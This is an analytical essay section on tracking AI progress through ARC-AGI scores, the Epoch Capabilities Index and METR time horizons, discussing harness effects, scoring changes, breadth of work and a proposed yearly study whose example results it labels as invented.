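The ARC tests have the best-known dated scores. Most of the ARC-AGI-2 scores below come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), and the o3 figure comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025). The November 2026 scores appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026).

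| Test | Date | System | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | None reported | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | NVARC | Competition entry | 24.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | None reported | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Poetiq's refinement loop | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | None reported | 68.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | None reported | 84.6% |
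| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | None reported | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | Standard | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
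| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 79% |

With the Standard harness, the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.5% to 79% in eight months. A reader who ignored the harness column might compare April's 0.43% with November's 100% and credit GPT-6.2 Astra with about 30 points that it gets only in the adapted setup.

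The scoring also changed in April, when the human baseline moved from the second-best player to the median. If the median player took 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best, the same play would now score 2.25 times as much, and the launch score of 0.5% would become about 1.1%. This correction is small compared with the rise in scores. RHAE also squares the ratio of human to agent actions, which has a larger effect. An agent that finished every level would score 7.8% if it took 3.6 times as many actions as people and 62.7% if it took 1.26 times as many, so an eightfold rise in the score can reflect less than a threefold gain in efficiency.

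Scores near zero contain very little information. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in the spring, less than half of GPT-5.5's 0.43%, but both failed almost everything. ARC Prize learned more from the replays. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 came up with more theories, including correct ones, but didn't commit to them. In one game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what a click did, then failed the second, which depended on the click's actual effect.

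The table also shows roughly how long AI systems took to reach human level on each test. ARC-AGI-1 came out in November 2019, and an average online worker solved 77% of its public evaluation tasks. OpenAI's o3 was the first AI system to match that, five years later at the end of 2024, at about $4,500 per puzzle. On ARC-AGI-2, Vahdati and colleagues report that the average test-taker solved 60%. Opus 4.6 passed that score eleven months after the test came out. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 within six months of the test's release.

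These times fell quickly, but three tests from one organisation are a small sample, and each test drew more attention than the last. The 2024 contest offered $600,000 for scoring above 85% and attracted more than 1,430 teams. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format of ARC-AGI-1, so developers had been preparing for that kind of puzzle for years before ARC-AGI-2 came out.

Differences in spending also complicate the comparison. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* says that competition entries get $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. Poetiq's system scored 54%, compared with NVARC's 24%, but it spent $30 per puzzle, roughly 70 times the competition allowance. Competition winners and commercial models therefore belong in separate series.

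For commercial models, later progress on ARC-AGI-2 contradicts the conclusion Vahdati and colleagues drew from the scores available in February 2026. They found that every kind of method did two to three times worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and inferred a fundamental weakness at combining rules. The best competition entries did fall that far, from 55.5% to 24.0%, but Opus 4.6 fell only from 93.0% to 68.8%, and Gemini 3 Deep Think from about 96% to 84.6%. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had nearly completed ARC-AGI-2.

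### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A test that goes from 3% to 95.8% in eighteen months can't provide a long series. The research organisation Epoch AI joins many short series together in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Examiners use similar statistics to compare students who sat different papers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

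$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose an easy test has difficulty 130, a hard one has difficulty 150, and both have a slope of 0.1. One model took only the easy test and another took only the hard one, and each scored 50%, so their capabilities are 130 and 150. But nobody knows the difficulties in advance, and these two scores alone can't show that the models are 20 points apart. The distance comes from a third model that took both tests. It scored 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one, which places it 10 points above the easy test's difficulty and 10 below the hard one's. With hundreds of models and many benchmarks, Epoch estimates all the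 capabilities, difficulties and slopes together.

The zero point and unit size of Epoch's scale are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures every other model relative to those two.

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which work through a problem privately before answering. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. At the same pace, results improve faster on some tests than on others. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more points to go from 20% to 80% on the test, which takes eleven months at the current pace. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, is equally difficult but has a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points, or two and a half years.

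Reading the latest few months of a trend is risky. Epoch's line ends with Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June 2026. None of the models in the data from the next two months beat it, while an extension of the line rose to 164.5 by mid-August, so a reader might reasonably have suspected a slowdown. Then GPT-6 Astra came out in September and scored 166, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, when the extended line stood at 165.3. (The match isn't exact, because scores shift as Epoch adds data. GPT-5.6 Sol moved from 161 to 162 between the two analyses.)

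The index is a better guide to capability than to breadth. Epoch AI acknowledges that describing a model with one number is an over-simplification, and Lee's separate scores for mathematics and software engineering show differences that the index obscures. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 despite a lower overall score. Like any average, the index would rise if the next Astra improved only in mathematics.

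A more fundamental objection, from Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which every extra point means the same amount of improvement. Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI, but that depends on the logistic curve in the formula. A different curve could stretch one end of the scale and compress the other. We can therefore be less sure that progress sped up from 6 points a year to 14 than that Fable 5 is more capable than o1, a ranking that would hold on any sensible scale.

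A trend at a single company needs to be interpreted with even more care. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal evidence at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous nineteen months, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

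Epoch's public scores allow a crude check. Anthropic's best score rose by 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast, up to Fable 5. But Anthropic was three points behind GPT-5 when the faster period began and in the lead when it ended, so some of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up.

### METR's time horizons

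METR's own series uses a more intuitive unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon is not the agent's running time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's on tasks the agent completes.

METR fits a curve to each agent's results,

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

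where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. Here $\alpha$ reflects the agent's overall ability, and $\beta$ is how much harder the agent finds a task that is twice as long. The 50% horizon is the time at which the right-hand side equals zero.

Requiring 80% success shortens the horizon a lot. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. An 80% success rate is odds of four to one, so these two figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.56, which means each doubling of task length cuts GPT-5's odds of success by a little over 40%. If the same curve held at 95%, the horizon would be under four minutes. METR doesn't publish horizons at such high reliability because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

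A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in each group could rely on GPT-5 for tasks much longer than 25 minutes.

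| Model | Release or report | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about one working week |

The three figures from December 2025 to May 2026 come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR first put Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, then corrected a mistake in its analysis. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

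METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024. In January 2026 it estimated 4.3 months for the period since 2023, and Faisal gives the latest figure as 3.6 months. A doubling time calculated from two rows of the table depends heavily on which rows are used. The horizon doubled every 2.5 months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, but about every 4.6 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6.

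The ECI gives a similar pace. When Epoch launched it, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so a rise of 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months. This agreement is some evidence that neither series is badly miscalculated, but both can miss the same things, since neither covers much work that computers can't grade.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found problems with METR's time horizons but don't challenge their exponential growth. Their paper, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, replacing the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,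 although both are tenfold rises.

The human times are also uncertain, and for 29% of the tasks METR used an expert's estimate because it had no valid measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried several ways of allowing for this uncertainty. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that changes every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. But if METR had recruited stronger engineers for its harder tasks, the error would be larger for longer tasks and could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

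### How the horizon varies with the kind of work

Longer horizons are evidence of greater breadth only if they appear in many kinds of work. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR warns against that reading on its page. It found similar exponential growth in other domains but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

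The November update added longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, where a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". There are still too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time for judgment.

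Companies' internal data show an even larger difference. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons in real work at OpenAI and Google with estimates based on the models' ECI scores and METR's chart. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the companies' figures as about 16 minutes and nine minutes, so the estimates were roughly nine and six hours.

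METR may still have measured its own tasks correctly, since Naam's estimates are converted from another index and the companies' records of real work don't follow METR's procedure. METR also says that its times represent someone with little background knowledge of a project, such as a new hire, whereas real work draws on months of shared context. But OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than Naam's estimates did. If that continues, agents will keep getting better at benchmark tasks without becoming useful for a proportionally wider range of work.

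In a smaller example from Epoch's own staff, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's daily work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

METR could measure breadth by publishing its time horizons separately for, say, 30 kinds of work and counting those with an 80% horizon above one hour. Progress would be fast but narrow if the count rose from three to four while the software horizon grew from a day to a month.

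### The missing series, and a study to supply it

There is almost no public data on human hours per new environment, though the other three series have at least a few points. Rodionov compared one unchanged agent with a custom one, using two generations of model. The ARC tests and OSWorld give some times to human level. On OSWorld, a model matched human newcomers after about two years. The closest available figure for hours is an estimate by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's developers of how long it takes to set up a benchmark. Firms that install agents for customers presumably log their engineers' time to bill for it, but they don't publish the logs.

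A university or foundation could collect all four series in one yearly study. Suppose it starts in 2027 with 30 obscure programs and games from several genres, with ten tasks in each. Ten people who have never used an environment try its tasks, and their median score becomes the pass mark. An agent with a fixed harness then attempts all 30. The researchers keep this panel secret and use it every year. Each year after that, they also assemble a fresh panel of 30 in the same way and run both the new agent and the old one on it.

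In ten environments chosen at random from each new panel, engineers try to improve the agent's score with custom work. After 40 hours they record the rise in score, which gives a specialisation gap for a fixed amount of effort. They then continue until the agent reaches the pass mark or they have spent 200 hours in total. Other engineers, assigned at random, do the same for the old agent with the same coding tools. All the results below are invented.

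| | 2027 agent, 2027 panel | 2028 agent, 2027 panel | 2027 agent, 2028 panel | 2028 agent, 2028 panel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Environments passed without custom work (of 30) | 12 | 21 | 9 | 15 |
| Median hours to reach the pass mark (ten environments) | 80 | – | 100 | 40 |
| Environments abandoned after 200 hours (of ten) | 2 | – | 3 | 2 |
| Average gap after 40 hours (points) | 18 | – | 20 | 14 |

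Comparing each agent only on its own year's panel would have shown breadth rising from 12 environments to 15. But the old agent passed only nine environments on the 2028 panel, so that panel was harder and the real gain was six. The same correction makes the fall in engineering hours larger, from 100 to 40 rather than 80 to 40. On the 2027 panel, the new agent passed nine more environments than the old one. That gain is three larger than on the 2028 panel, which could mean that some of the 2027 panel had leaked into the new agent's training, or simply that more of its environments had been within reach.

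The dashes are deliberate. The study measures engineering hours only in new environments because, once engineers have connected an agent to a program, their notes and code make the next connection easier.

The first row also gives the time to human level. An unchanged agent passed half of the 2027 panel within a year, and half of the 2028 panel immediately. To separate the model's effect from the harness's, the researchers could run the 2028 model in the 2027 harness. If that combination passed 13 environments in the new panel, the new model alone would account for four of the six environments gained, and the other two would also need the new harness.

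One year's results would still be weak evidence. Suppose the new agent passed eight environments that the old one failed, and failed two that the old one passed. If the agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. Three years with the same split would total 24 to 6, and equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 700 times.

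The study would be expensive but feasible. Building OSWorld took about five hours per task, so 300 tasks would take about 1,500 hours. Customising two agents for ten environments would take at most 4,000 more. At $100 an hour, the labour would cost up to about $550,000 a year, plus computing and payments to the human newcomers. Keeping the old agents available may be harder than keeping the study funded, because companies withdraw old models. The study should therefore include at least one model with downloadable weights, which the researchers can keep.

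### Errors that look like progress, or hide it

Once a test is saturated, with the best models scoring near 100%, it can't measure further progress. METR says its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it used until this autumn, because the best models failed too few of the tasks. Epoch's index includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, so a very strong model might not qualify until somebody writes harder tests. The yearly study will also need harder environments in its fresh panels once an agent passes nearly all 30, and the researchers will have to rerun the old agents to link the panels.

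A change in a benchmark's mix of tasks can create a trend by itself. An agent that completes 80% of programming tasks and 20% of office tasks would score 50% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, and 65% if the designers later made three-quarters of the tasks programming. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and changed its evaluation software, but it reran only 14 of its 33 earlier models. Comparisons among those 14 and newer models don't depend on the old and new suites giving similar results, but comparisons with the other 19 do.

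The harness also changes across METR's series. For each model, METR staff try a small set of practice tasks, choose a harness such as ReAct, Claude Code or Codex, and fix obvious problems before the main test. This is a good way to find out what each model can do at the time. But harnesses have improved along with models since 2023, and the chart labels each point with the model's name, so gains from better harnesses look like gains from better models. Also running every model in one old, simple harness would show how much of the growth remains without harness improvements.

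Designers can also exaggerate progress by choosing tasks because current models fail them. ARC-AGI-2's designers set out to resist the methods that had worked on ARC-AGI-1, which was a sensible way to make a lasting test, but choosing tasks this way makes the starting score artificially low. Suppose a model fails 400 tasks out of 1,000 and the designers keep only those 400. Its score on the new benchmark is zero by construction. If some of its failures were bad luck, the same model might complete 60 of the tasks on a second attempt, raising its score to 15% without any improvement. A different model of equal overall ability, with different weaknesses, might complete 160 and score 40%, which would look like a breakthrough. The designers can remove the effect of luck by running the original model on the 400 tasks again and publishing the second score as the starting point. To find out whether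 the other model is better or just different, they need to run both models on all 1,000 tasks.
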